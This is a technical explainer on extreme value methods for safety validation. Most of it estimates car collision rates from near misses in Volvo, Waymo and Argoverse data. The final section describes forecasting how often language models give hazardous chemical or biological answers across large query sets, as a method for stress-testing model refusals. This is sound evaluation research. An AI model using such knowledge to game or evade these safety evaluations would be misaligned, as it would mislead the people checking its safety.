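The 30-second gap stops one hard braking manoeuvre from counting several times, but a half-hour traffic jam could still produce up to 60 peaks from the same driver in the same conditions. The team treated the peaks as independent, so any remaining clustering would make their intervals too narrow. An analyst who preferred block maxima could define blocks by distance. Blocks of 1,000 kilometres would give 250 maxima from the larger field test, each the worst of about 22 peaks above the lowest threshold the team used.

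### One second from a collision, at two speeds

The team compared two scores. The first was time to collision (TTC), adjusted for the vehicles' current acceleration. The second was the brake threat number (BTN), the deceleration a car needs to avoid hitting the vehicle in front, divided by the most it can achieve. If the gap is $d$ metres, the closing speed is $v$ metres per second, and the car in front is slowing at $b$ metres per second squared, then

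$$\text{BTN} = \frac{v^2/(2d) + b}{9.82}.$$

At a BTN of 0.25 the driver needs a quarter of full braking. Above 1, braking alone can't prevent the collision. The formula assumes that the car can always brake at 9.82 metres per second squared, which it can't do on a wet or icy road.

Suppose that a car is closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 5 metres ahead, which is travelling at a steady speed. The TTC is one second and the BTN is 0.25, so gentle braking is enough. If the closing speed is 20 metres per second and the gap is 20 metres, the TTC is still one second, but the BTN is 1.02 and the driver can no longer stop in time. When the vehicle in front keeps a steady speed,

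$$\text{BTN} = \frac{v}{2 \times 9.82 \times \text{TTC}},$$

so the TTC at which braking becomes useless grows in proportion to the closing speed.

An inevitable collision state is a situation in which no action can prevent a collision. BTN measures how close a car is to such a state if the driver only brakes, and a steering threat number does the same for swerving. Time to brake is the number of seconds left before braking can no longer prevent the collision.

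Neither TTC nor BTN detects tailgating. If one car follows another at a distance of 10 metres and both travel at a constant 25 metres per second, TTC is infinite and BTN is zero. Time headway, the time the following car needs to cover the gap, is only 0.4 seconds. But headway doesn't depend on whether the gap is closing, so steady tailgating and an imminent crash can have the same headway.

### Two scores from the same drives

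Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2016), in *Comparing Collision Threat Measures for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested both scores on about 21,000 kilometres of driving, mainly in Sweden. The tail fitted to TTC ended before reaching a collision, and even the pessimistic bound of the 95% interval levelled off between one and two seconds. The tail fitted to BTN passed 1, and the lower confidence limit was one collision in 120,000 kilometres.

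*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2017) repeated the comparison on about 250,000 kilometres, driven mostly in Germany and Sweden. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) used the same field test to check the BTN estimates against crash statistics. The table combines both papers' results.

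| Score | Threshold | Estimated distance between collisions | Lower end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTN | 0.17 | 3.0 million km | 1.2 million km |
| BTN | 0.26 | 5.7 million km | 0.8 million km |
| BTN | 0.351 | over 10 billion km | 2.8 million km |
| TTC | 2.43 s | no collision ever | no collision ever |
| TTC | 2.48 s | no collision ever | no collision ever |

The team attributes the failure of TTC to speed. Most of the 1,000 most extreme TTC values came from cars travelling below 10 metres per second, compared with almost none of the 1,000 most extreme BTN values. A short TTC is often harmless at such low speeds. The TTC model therefore extrapolated mainly from slow traffic, in which drivers routinely came close and stopped without difficulty. Other researchers have corrected for this by adding speed to the model, but the team preferred a score that did not need this correction.

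The shape parameter also depends on the scale used to measure severity. If the chance of a TTC below $t$ shrinks in proportion to $t^{\alpha}$ as $t$ approaches zero, negated TTC has shape $-1/\alpha$ and $1/\text{TTC}$ has shape $+1/\alpha$, even though both rank events in the same order. At a fixed closing speed, BTN is proportional to $1/\text{TTC}$, so a negative shape for TTC and a positive one for BTN are unsurprising.

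A positive shape parameter gives a collision rate above zero for any car, including one that never crashes. This weakens the team's 2016 suggestion that a score with a heavier tail is preferable because it allows an estimate of the collision rate. The stronger argument for BTN is that equal values represent similar danger at different speeds.

### Three rules and three thresholds

Changing the BTN threshold altered the estimate almost as much as changing the score. From the same drives, a threshold of 0.206 gave an estimate of one collision every 1.5 million kilometres, while 0.351 gave one every 10 billion-plus kilometres, a more than 6,000-fold difference.

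The estimates differ because observed values above a BTN of about 0.4 were less extreme than the fits at lower thresholds predicted, and several lay close together around 0.55. The team suspects that drivers respond differently once a situation becomes serious. A low threshold provides more data but means extrapolating from moderate braking, whereas a high one limits the data to the few emergencies. The threshold of 0.17 left 5,429 peaks, or one every 46 kilometres, while 0.337 left only 176. The estimate from the lower threshold implies that one in 65,000 of its peaks would reach a BTN of 1.

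The team wanted an automatic rule to replace the graphical method, since a manufacturer would have to repeat the analysis for many datasets. They tried three. One calculates the shape $\xi_i$ from the $i$ largest values, for every $i$, and chooses the number of values $k$ that minimises

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \le k} i^{\beta}\,\bigl|\xi_i - \operatorname{median}(\xi_1,\dots,\xi_k)\bigr|.$$

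This rule favours a range where the shape parameter hardly changes. The constant $\beta$, between 0 and 0.5, sets how much weight the larger samples get. Another rule uses squared differences from $\xi_k$ instead of distances from the median. The remaining rule converts each value into its probability under the fitted distribution and checks that these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

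For BTN, the three rules gave thresholds of 0.337, 0.170 and 0.190. For TTC, they gave nearly identical thresholds of 2.48, 2.43 and 2.47 seconds, yet the resulting models predicted no collisions. Agreement between rules is therefore poor evidence that a score is suitable.

*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with field data from Volvo cars. The researchers from Volvo, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology and Chalmers kept BTN as the score and chose the threshold by multi-criteria optimisation, which balances several measures of a good threshold. Their framework produces a mean time between failures with a confidence interval. Choosing the threshold by rule makes the choice repeatable and stops an analyst from picking whichever one gives the most convenient answer. The rule can't show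 whether moderate braking or rare emergencies are the better guide to collisions, and that choice was the main reason the 2017 estimates differed.

### How strong the check against crash records is

The team calculated their reference figure from German statistics for 2014. Drivers covered about 740 billion kilometres and had 2.4 million accidents, of which almost 16% were rear-end collisions. The team assumed that the driver's own car caused half of these, which gives one such collision per 3.85 million kilometres.

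The halving looks like a mistake, because the 740 billion kilometres include the driving of both cars in every crash, and a two-car rear-end crash has one striking car. Counting one striking car per crash, drivers hit the car in front about once every 1.9 million kilometres. The team's American cross-check, 2.2 to 3.5 million kilometres, includes the same halving.

The correction matters most for the high thresholds. The team reported that the intervals for BTN all included the crash statistics. But at a threshold of 0.337, the interval began at 3.74 million kilometres, only just below their reference and well above the corrected reference of 1.9 million. The interval at 0.351 also excludes the corrected reference. The estimates at 0.17 and 0.26 remain compatible with it.

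An estimated distance between collisions longer than the national average may still be right for these drivers, who were trained, rested and employed to test cars, but nobody knows their true collision rate. At the corrected German average, 250,000 kilometres of driving would produce only 0.13 collisions, so even an average driver would probably have had none. The team treated closeness to the national figure as a sign of a good threshold, but explained a large departure from it by the drivers' skill. The comparison with the national average does count against TTC, since even excellent drivers sometimes hit the car in front, but it is too loose to show that BTN gives the right rate.

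A car with a BTN above 1 can no longer avoid a collision by braking, but the driver may still swerve. The model therefore estimates how often cars pass that point, whereas crash records count only actual collisions.

Nilsson and colleagues calculated that the method needs 45 times less driving than counting collisions does. They compared the field test, at its most favourable threshold, with the 11.2 million collision-free kilometres needed to establish the same lower limit of 3.74 million. The lower limits at thresholds of 0.17 and 0.26 give savings of about 15 and 10 times. These are still large, but they depend on the fitted tail being right.

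The project also did not settle whether the method works for automated driving. Morando's *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control (ACC)* used BTN to compare human drivers with a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front. The system appeared riskier than the humans, which Morando attributes to an unusually cautious human baseline. That is plausible, but only a comparison with more typical drivers could confirm it.

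### A monitor for cars already on the road

Even a car that passes its tests may be less safe than required. Åsljung therefore proposes using the same extrapolation after release. The fleet keeps recording its near misses, and the operator repeatedly estimates the time between failures and tests it against the safety requirement. If the estimated time is short enough, the operator stops the cars rather than waiting for collisions.

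Suppose the requirement is at most one collision in 10 million kilometres, and a faulty release has one per million. A collision in the first million kilometres would not prove the release faulty, because a fleet that just met the requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one. A second collision within two million kilometres would be much stronger evidence, because the same fleet would have less than a 2% chance of two or more. An operator who only counted collisions would therefore typically wait for two. In the field test, 250,000 kilometres of driving gave a BTN interval from 1.2 to 8.4 million kilometres, narrow enough to reveal a tenfold shortfall if the model is right. The faulty fleet would average only a quarter of a collision in 250,000 kilometres.

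An operator who runs an ordinary test at the 5% significance level every day will eventually stop a safe fleet by chance. The monitor therefore uses sequential testing, which sets stricter limits to account for the repeated tests. Medical researchers use similar methods to decide whether to stop a trial early.

Åsljung and his co-workers tested the monitor in a simulated development project. The system under test was adaptive cruise control with emergency braking, in scenarios where other cars cut into the car's lane. Compared with counting failures, the monitor stopped unsafe versions much sooner and significantly reduced the risk from releasing them.

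The simulation also showed how much the definition of the score matters. The usual BTN is calculated as if both vehicles will keep their current acceleration. If a car is closing at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away and the one in front is braking at 4 metres per second squared, the BTN is 0.53. Without that braking it would be 0.13. The driver in front can therefore produce a high score by tapping the brake, even if little danger follows. Åsljung's team devised a retrospective version based on what the vehicles went on to do. It recorded a quarter as many failures as the predictive version, with a similar reduction in risk.

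The simulation was a favourable test because the system was simple and the danger came from traffic that the score was designed to measure. Åsljung names a larger field test as the next step. Until someone runs one, an operator has good reason to keep counting collisions as well as using the monitor, since some collisions may happen without more near misses.

### When near misses and collisions have different causes

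The severity score must vary continuously so that an analyst can see events getting closer to the harm. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, adds that equal scores must represent equal danger in different situations, and that a definite value must mark the collision or the point where it becomes unavoidable. Time to collision (TTC) is continuous and has a definite endpoint, but the same value represents different levels of danger at different speeds.

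Extrapolation depends on the distances between severity scores as well as their order, because those distances determine the shape of the tail. Subset simulation, which repeatedly selects the most dangerous simulated runs and explores variations of them, depends mainly on the order. When Åsljung used it, all the scores he tried gave failure rates fairly close to the true one.

The endpoint must also be the harm that the analyst cares about. Nilsson and colleagues describe an earlier study that used the time before a car crosses the edge of the road as its score. It predicted about 12 departures a year on a stretch of road with 1.8 departure crashes a year. These figures can both be right, because most drivers who leave the road recover without crashing. BTN similarly treats a dented bumper and a fatal crash as the same endpoint, although serious crashes are much rarer. Åsljung suggests developing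 scores that include the severity of the outcome.

A harder requirement is that high scores and actual harm have the same causes. In an earlier study of ordinary drivers, Jonasson and Rootzén fitted a block maxima model to time to collision in near misses and estimated a collision rate 175 times lower than the observed rate. Almost all of the 14 rear-end collisions happened in slow traffic, but the near misses came from free-flowing traffic. Poor radar data also left only 29 usable near misses, so it is hard to tell how much each problem contributed to the error.

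That study also raises a problem with BTN. If most rear-end collisions happen in slow traffic, BTN may be measuring a different problem, because almost all of its most extreme values come from faster driving. Nilsson and colleagues argue that slow-speed collisions often result from inattention, which is less likely among trained test drivers. This could explain why their data contain few such events, but it also means that the data are weak evidence of how often ordinary drivers crash through inattention.

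The general objection is the same as for junctions where impatient drivers cause the near misses and inattentive drivers cause the crashes. A driver who never looks up may crash with no near miss first. Nilsson and colleagues accept part of this. They expect the score to reflect small safety margins and inattention, but not rarer causes such as a heart attack at the wheel. For an automated car, they expect it to reveal late detection of an obstacle, but not the failure of one of two computers that back each other up.

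They reply that engineers know far more about the parts of an automated car than about what may go wrong with a human driver. Engineers can therefore test many of the hidden causes separately and verify that each is rare enough. If two computers fail independently, each on one trip in 10,000, both fail on one trip in 100 million. An engineer can add that risk to the one extrapolated from near misses.

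This works for failures that someone has thought of, and the calculation fails if a single software error can disable both computers. It helps less with an obstacle that the car never detects. The score comes from the car's own sensors, so a pedestrian or stopped lorry that they miss adds nothing to it, however close the car passes. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) identifies only one significant threat to the validity of this kind of analysis: the chosen score may not meet the mathematical conditions for extreme value theory. An undetected obstacle is a separate threat, because the recorded scores could follow the theory and still omit the events that lead to a crash. Recording the same drives with an independent set of sensors would reveal some of these events.

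## Waymo and Argoverse driving logs: one encounter as one block

Some developers of automated vehicles have published recordings of what their cars' sensors detected, including how nearby human drivers interacted. Most of these recordings are clips of 10 to 20 seconds, far too short for blocks of an hour or a signal cycle, so researchers have tried using each encounter between two vehicles as a block.

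Anis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety*, did this with recordings from Waymo robotaxis at six sites, two each in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Each recording lasts 20 seconds, at 10 frames per second. The paper implies one recording per site, which would make the whole dataset two minutes of traffic.

In every frame, the team calculated the time to collision (TTC) for each pair of vehicles, including pairs that did not involve the Waymo car. They projected both vehicles forward in two dimensions, assuming constant acceleration and steering angle, so the TTC covers turning and lane-changing conflicts as well as rear-end ones. They kept only TTCs between 0.1 and 3 seconds, then negated each pair's smallest remaining value to get that pair's block maximum. The six sites supplied between 45 and 108 maxima each, 422 in total.

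### How an encounter differs from an hour

Using each encounter as a block ensures that no block is empty and lets the analyst relate each near miss to the speeds of the vehicles involved instead of average traffic conditions. This choice also separates the risk per encounter from the number of encounters, so traffic growth that only adds encounters leaves the fitted curve unchanged.

The drawback of using one encounter as a block is that the extreme value theorem applies to the largest of many observations. An encounter contains only one near miss, while an hour at a busy junction contains dozens. The encounter's 200 frames are not separate observations, because each reading depends almost entirely on the one before. When two cars approach each other at constant speed, for example, the TTC falls by exactly 0.1 seconds per frame. The smallest TTC in an encounter is in effect a single draw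 from the distribution of encounter severity, and the theorem does not imply that such draws follow a GEV distribution. Taking the worst of every ten encounters would come closer to the theorem's conditions but would leave only about ten maxima at the busiest site.

Encounters also vary in length. In the paper's worked example, vehicles 30 and 46 are on a collision course for four frames, while vehicles 21 and 46 are on one for all six frames shown and come within 1.647 seconds of colliding. A longer encounter has more chances to produce a short TTC, so the maxima need not be identically distributed even if the traffic never changes.

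In the same example, vehicle 46 is in two blocks at once, so both maxima change if it brakes hard. The first Los Angeles site had 108 pairs but only about 77 vehicles in view at a time, so each vehicle belonged to almost three pairs on average. Even a correlation of 0.05 between the severities of any two pairs would make the average of 108 pairs only as precise as the average of 17 independent ones. A single clip per site also gives no information about how much one 20-second scene differs from the next.

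Converting the result to a yearly rate is also harder. The formula Anis and colleagues give multiplies by the number of blocks in a year. That number is known when the blocks are daylight hours, but nobody knows how many pairs of vehicles come within three seconds of colliding at a site in a year, and a 20-second clip is a poor basis for estimating it.

### The collisions that the fitted curves imply

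The team fitted Bayesian hierarchical models that pooled the two sites in each city. The table shows their average estimates for the simplest model, which has the same parameters for every encounter in a city. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, come from putting those estimates into the collision formula, $R = 1 - G(0)$.

| City | Pairs | Location | Scale | Shape | Collision chance per encounter | Expected collisions among these pairs |
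|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 153 | −2.50 s | 0.43 s | +0.30 | 3.4% | 5.2 |
| Phoenix | 106 | −1.47 s | 0.81 s | −0.55 | 0.05% | 0.05 |
| Los Angeles | 163 | −1.89 s | 0.73 s | +0.02 | 7.9% | 12.8 |

If the Los Angeles data are two 20-second clips, the model implies a collision about every three seconds. The Phoenix estimate looks more reasonable, but only because the fitted tail happens to end 0.02 seconds past zero. Changing the shape parameter from −0.546 to −0.555 would reduce the estimate to zero.

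The Phoenix estimate also depends heavily on the choice of model. Adding the vehicles' speeds and accelerations to the model improved the deviance information criterion (DIC) from 225 to 207 and moved the shape parameter from −0.55 to about 0.02. With the new model's baseline values, the same formula gives a collision in 1 out of 13 encounters, about 160 times the earlier rate. Higher speeds raise the estimate further.

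Part of this jump may be an artefact of the fitting. The new shape has a mean of 0.015, a standard deviation of 0.015 and a 95% interval from 0.0003 to 0.055. An exponential distribution starting at zero with a mean of 0.015 has almost exactly those figures. The fitting procedure therefore probably excluded negative shapes, although the paper describes a prior that allows any value from −1 to 1. The Los Angeles shape in the table has the same pattern, so the best-fitting value there may be negative too. With the same location and scale, any shape below −0.39 would give Los Angeles no collisions.

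*Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) recommends using return levels when crash estimates are this unstable, but they would not help much here because the level exceeded once in 100 encounters is already well past zero in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

### What the three-second limit does to the tail

Suppose that $G$ describes all encounters, including those with a TTC above three seconds. The encounters that the team kept then have the distribution

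$$G_c(z) = \frac{G(z) - G(c)}{1 - G(c)}, \qquad z > c = -3,$$

which is not a GEV distribution. Fitting an ordinary GEV to them can make the tail look heavier than it is. For example, suppose that the distance past the three-second limit follows an exponential distribution, whose true shape is 0. A GEV that matches the mean, spread and skewness of those values (using L-moments, which are weighted averages of the ordered data) has a shape of +0.24. The limit has removed the mild encounters, which leaves a lopsided distribution, and the GEV accounts for the lopsidedness with a heavy tail. If encounters pass the limit by 0.4 seconds on average, the true chance of a collision is 1 in 1,800, but the fitted GEV gives 1 in 340.

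The San Francisco shape parameter of +0.30 is close to this artificial value, so the limit may have produced much of it. But the limit does not explain why the estimated collision rate there is so high. The average TTC was 2.1 seconds, 0.9 seconds below the limit. An exponential tail with a mean of 0.9 seconds would give a collision probability of 3.6%, about the same as the GEV's 3.4%.

An analyst can correct for the upper limit on TTC by dividing the GEV density by $1 - G(c)$ in the likelihood, or by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the values beyond the limit. If the log also contains the milder encounters, the analyst can left-censor them instead. None of these methods corrects for the lower limit of 0.1 seconds, which removed the values closest to a collision. At four of the six sites, the smallest TTC kept was exactly 0.1 seconds.

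The data do not look much like the tail of a distribution. In a tail, severe values should be rarer than mild ones, but the average TTC at both Phoenix sites and the first Los Angeles site was between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds, in the more severe half of the permitted range. Either drivers in these cities routinely come within about a second of a crash, or the score overstates the danger.

### Why ordinary driving can score as a near miss

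The score treats each vehicle as a circle around its centre. A circle that encloses a typical car in the data, 4.8 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, has a radius of 2.6 metres. When two such cars travel side by side in neighbouring lanes with their centres 3.5 metres apart, their circles overlap even though the gap between the cars is 1.4 metres. The score can therefore count a car as being on a collision course when it is only drawing level with another.

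Assuming constant steering causes similar errors. Halfway through a left turn, a car's projected path keeps curving, perhaps into a queue of waiting vehicles, until the driver straightens the wheel. The projection may be wrong for only a few frames, but the block maximum comes from the worst frame.

Even a correct TTC describes what would happen if nobody reacted. Drivers usually do react, and they have the most reason to brake or swerve in the last second. The number of encounters may therefore fall sharply as TTC nears zero, and a smooth curve fitted to TTCs of one or two seconds would miss this drop. The Chalmers and Volvo team suspected a similar change in drivers' behaviour once hard braking became necessary.

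Many of these vehicles were also barely moving, so the scores have the same weakness as the TTCs from slow traffic in the Volvo field test. At the second Los Angeles site, the two vehicles in a conflicting pair averaged 1.1 and 0.9 metres per second, slower than walking pace.

### A check against other near misses

Waymo had removed the exact locations and dates from the recordings, so Anis and colleagues could not compare their estimates with crash records. Instead, they fitted their preferred model to part of the data and used it to estimate how many of the remaining encounters would have a TTC below various thresholds. The model's parameters varied with speed and acceleration, and between sites. The table shows their results summed over all six sites and, separately, for the first Los Angeles site.

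| TTC below | Estimated, all sites | Observed, all sites | Estimated, first Los Angeles site | Observed, first Los Angeles site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 s | 8.8 | 6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.5 s | 22.4 | 15 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 s | 49.0 | 38 | 16.7 | 23 |
| 0.9 s | 83.3 | 76 | 29.8 | 34 |

The team concluded that the model predicts too many of the most severe near misses and too few milder ones. The shortfall in milder ones comes mostly from the first Los Angeles site. Across the other five sites, the model still predicts 53.5 encounters below 0.9 seconds, compared with 42 observed.

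An overestimate at 0.2 seconds casts doubt on an extrapolation to zero, although two observed events are too few to measure the error. The table also conflicts with the published parameters. At the first Los Angeles site, the preferred model has a scale of 0.81 seconds and a shape of 0.02. With those values, the estimated count should fall by a factor of at most about 2.4 between 0.9 and 0.2 seconds, but in the table it falls by a factor of 33. If the table is right, the fitted tail is much thinner than the parameters imply, and the true collision estimates are lower than those calculated above. If the parameters are right, the validation overstates how well the model performs.

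### Twenty-eight sites in Miami

Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, addressed some of these problems using Argoverse 2, a public dataset from the self-driving company Argo. COR stands for crash occurrence risk. They studied ten intersections and 18 one-way stretches of road along Biscayne Boulevard in Miami, each with dozens or hundreds of 11-second clips. They again treated each encounter within a clip as a block and kept only TTCs below about three seconds.

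They replaced the circles with rectangles of each vehicle's actual size, and reviewed the shortest TTCs by eye to rule out false overlaps. They also scored encounters between vehicles and the kerbs or medians beside them. The published test for the rectangles checks for corners that nearly coincide, so it might miss a car heading for the middle of another car's door.

The team fitted the model to 70% of the blocks and used it to predict which of the remaining 30% were severe, defined as those whose TTC fell below a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 seconds. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen severe block than to a randomly chosen milder one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

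| Encounter | Road stretches | Intersections |
|---|---|---|
| Between two vehicles | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Between a vehicle and a kerb or median | 0.79 | 0.75 |

These figures measure how well the model identifies severe near misses in recordings from the same road, and don't measure whether it identifies crashes. AUC also depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every small risk by ten would leave it unchanged. When the team compared predicted and observed counts, the model had again predicted too many severe near misses at the most severe thresholds and too few at the milder ones.

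Even the ranking is less impressive than it looks, because the model's inputs include the two vehicles' relative speed and distance at the moment of the shortest TTC. TTC is calculated mainly from those two quantities, so the inputs already contain most of the answer. The published coefficients for intersections seem to be per standard deviation. If so, the fitted tail ends 1.1 seconds short of a collision at average speed and distance, and the chance of a collision is about one in four for a pair one standard deviation faster and one standard deviation closer. A fairer test of a warning system would use measurements from a second or two earlier. It would also keep all the encounters from a clip together, since a random split can put one pair in the fitting data and another pair from the same scene in the test data.

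The sample is also a limitation, because Argo chose clips for their unusual or complicated behaviour and the team then excluded those with little interaction. They warn that their risk estimates apply to such situations, not to typical traffic, and that readers should not treat them as predictions of crash counts. The road's crash records were too imprecise about location to match with the near misses.

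*From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of the field, describes the Waymo and Miami studies as a pipeline from detailed vehicle movements to short-term crash risk. Neither study tested the last step, from near misses to crashes.

### Manoeuvres, drivers and clips as blocks

An encounter makes a better block when it has a clear beginning and end and the analyst knows how many encounters there were. The overtaking manoeuvres in Farah and Azevedo's (2017) *Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* met both conditions. In the study, 100 drivers used a simulator of a two-lane country road, where overtaking meant entering the oncoming lane. Each driver completed four of 16 scenarios, which varied the road, the amount of oncoming traffic and the speeds of the other vehicles. Farah and Azevedo recorded the time to collision (TTC) with the oncoming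 vehicle at the end of each manoeuvre, so each block contained a single measurement.

The drivers completed 1,287 manoeuvres, nine of which ended in a collision. Farah and Azevedo removed those nine before fitting so that they could be used to check the estimates. They also removed the milder manoeuvres, keeping TTCs up to about 1.5 seconds, so their data had an upper limit like Waymo's. Block maxima gave more stable results than peaks over threshold, but the threshold model's crash estimates responded more consistently to driving conditions. They then tested the fitted distributions on data from a second simulator experiment.

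The nine collisions amount to 0.7% of all manoeuvres. Half of the manoeuvres ended with a TTC below 1.98 seconds, so the collision rate among those below three seconds was at most about 1.4%. The Waymo parameters imply higher rates than that for ordinary city traffic in San Francisco and Los Angeles.

Farah and Azevedo argued that manoeuvres are independent if each involves one vehicle overtaking one other. That prevents two blocks from sharing a manoeuvre, but each driver contributed about 13 blocks, and a bold driver's manoeuvres are likely to resemble one another. In a simulator study of lane changes, Ali, Haque and Zheng avoided this problem by treating each participant as a block. This makes the sample much smaller and gives a risk per driver in that experiment, which the analyst has to convert into a risk per kilometre or per year.

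Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study that fitted GEV distributions to the last five seconds before each of 20 crashes. Because the study selected only blocks that ended in a crash, its distributions can't show how often crashes happen.

In *A Corridor-Level Pedestrian Crash Risk Assessment Framework Using Autonomous Vehicle Sensor Data*, Singh (2023) used the whole 11-second Argoverse clip as the block and compared the result with real crashes. The data covered conflicts between vehicles and pedestrians on Alton Road in Miami Beach, scored by post-encroachment time (PET). Of 6,533 clips, 474 contained at least one conflict, for a total of 581 conflicts. Clips with a conflict averaged only about 1.2 each, so these maxima were also close to single observations.

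The block maxima model estimated 8.1 crashes a year, compared with seven in the police records, while a threshold model estimated 13.3. Singh concluded that block maxima performed better, but the 95% interval ran from 0 to 116 for block maxima and from 0 to 406 for the threshold model. The match with the police records may also depend partly on how the thesis calculates a yearly figure. It multiplies the risk by the length of a year divided by the observed time. The 474 clips with conflicts last 87 minutes in total, and all 6,533 clips last 20 hours, so the choice between them as the observed time changes the yearly estimate by a factor of 14. Neither set is a fair sample of the road's traffic, because Argo picked the clips for their unusual behaviour.

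## Language model queries: forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can get a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. A near miss on the road leaves a measurable time or distance, but a harmless answer doesn't reveal how likely a harmful one was. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore measured how often each query would produce an unwanted behaviour if asked many times. They used the highest of these probabilities to forecast how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce that behaviour.

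### Turning a yes-or-no outcome into a score

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. If 3 of 100 sampled answers show it, the estimate is 3%. Because the probability is continuous rather than yes-or-no, an analyst can use it to rank queries even if none of them has caused a problem yet.

Because probabilities can't exceed 1, a straight line drawn through them would soon give impossible values. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each probability $p$ to an elicitation score,

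$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which has no upper or lower limit. A probability of 0.1% gives a score of −1.93, 10% gives −0.83, 50% gives +0.37 and 90% gives +2.25. The score measures how readily a query produces the behaviour, not how much harm results.

### Extending a line through the ten highest scores

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of all possible queries that score above $\psi$. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share follows a straight line:

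$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so $-\log n = aQ(n) + b$ and

$$Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Jones and colleagues print $\log n - b$ in this formula, which is a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the correct version in the course of testing the method. The forecast takes four steps:

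1. Calculate the scores of $m$ evaluation queries and keep the ten highest.
2. Assign the $i$-th highest score the share $i/(m+1)$.
3. Fit a line to the logarithms of these shares by least squares.
4. Calculate $Q(n)$ for the larger number of queries and convert it back to a probability with $p = \exp(-e^{-Q(n)})$.

Suppose an analyst tests 999 queries, and the ten highest scores are −1.25, −1.40, −1.46, −1.55, −1.58, −1.62, −1.66, −1.68, −1.70 and −1.72. These correspond to elicitation probabilities from 3.0% down to 0.4%. The fitted line has $a = -4.85$ and $b = -12.97$. For 100,000 queries, $\log n = 11.51$, so $Q(n) = -0.30$, and the worst query is forecast to fail about 26% of the time, compared with 3% for the worst query tested.

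The same line gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. In the example, about one query in 2.5 million would produce the behaviour at least half the time. This estimate is very sensitive to the top query's probability. If that probability were 2.1% instead of 3.0%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall only from 26% to 20%, but the behaviour frequency would fall to one in 10 million.

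Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces the behaviour when each gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i).$$

The probability that a model produces a rare behaviour at least once across many queries can be high even if no single query is likely to produce it. For example, 10,000 queries with a probability of 0.01% each have a 63% chance of producing the behaviour at least once.

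### How the forecast relates to block maxima

In this method a block is a number of queries, and the block maximum is the highest elicitation score among them. Suppose that the maximum of $k$ queries follows a GEV distribution $G$ with shape 0, location $\mu$ and scale $\sigma$. If the queries are independent and identically distributed, a single query stays at or below $z$ with probability $G(z)^{1/k}$. For large $z$,

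$$S(z) = 1 - G(z)^{1/k} \approx \frac{1}{k}\exp\left(-\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $z$ with slope $-1/\sigma$. Setting $S(z) = 1/n$ gives

$$Q(n) = \mu + \sigma\log(n/k),$$

which is the formula for merging $n/k$ blocks when the shape is 0. In the example, $\sigma$ is 0.206. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries merges 100 blocks and raises the location by $0.206 \times \log 100 = 0.95$, from −1.25 to −0.30.

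Jones and colleagues take ten values from a single block and fix the shape at 0, whereas Songchitruksa and Tarko took up to three values from each of 32 blocks and estimated the shape. Jones and colleagues justify their choice partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used. Searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so they expect a similar pattern. The analogy is a reason to try the assumption, but it doesn't prove that the shape is 0.

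The table shows how the worst-query forecast in the example depends on the shape, with the same location and scale at 1,000 queries.

| Queries | Shape −0.1 | Shape 0 | Shape +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 26% | 35% |
| 1 million | 29% | 43% | 64% |
| 100 million | 43% | 72% | 96% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these cases. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard large-sample formula in which the standard error of the estimated shape is $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of values beyond a threshold. With ten values and a shape near 0, the standard error is about 0.3. Fixing the shape makes the forecast more stable but doesn't remove the uncertainty about the shape, and the published forecasts don't include intervals that would show it.

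### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

The main tests covered 19 topics on which a model should refuse to give hazardous chemical or biological information. For each topic, another model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues divided these into sets of 100 to 1,000 queries for evaluation and sets of 10,000 to 90,000 to simulate deployment. They tested two Claude models, each before and after safety training.

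To save computation, the researchers mostly calculated the probability of one specified answer directly from the model's word probabilities instead of sampling answers. This takes a single pass through the model. The calculation misses every other wording of the same information, but it gives a precise value to check the forecasts against.

The comparison method, called log-normal, fits a normal distribution to all the elicitation scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table shows average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

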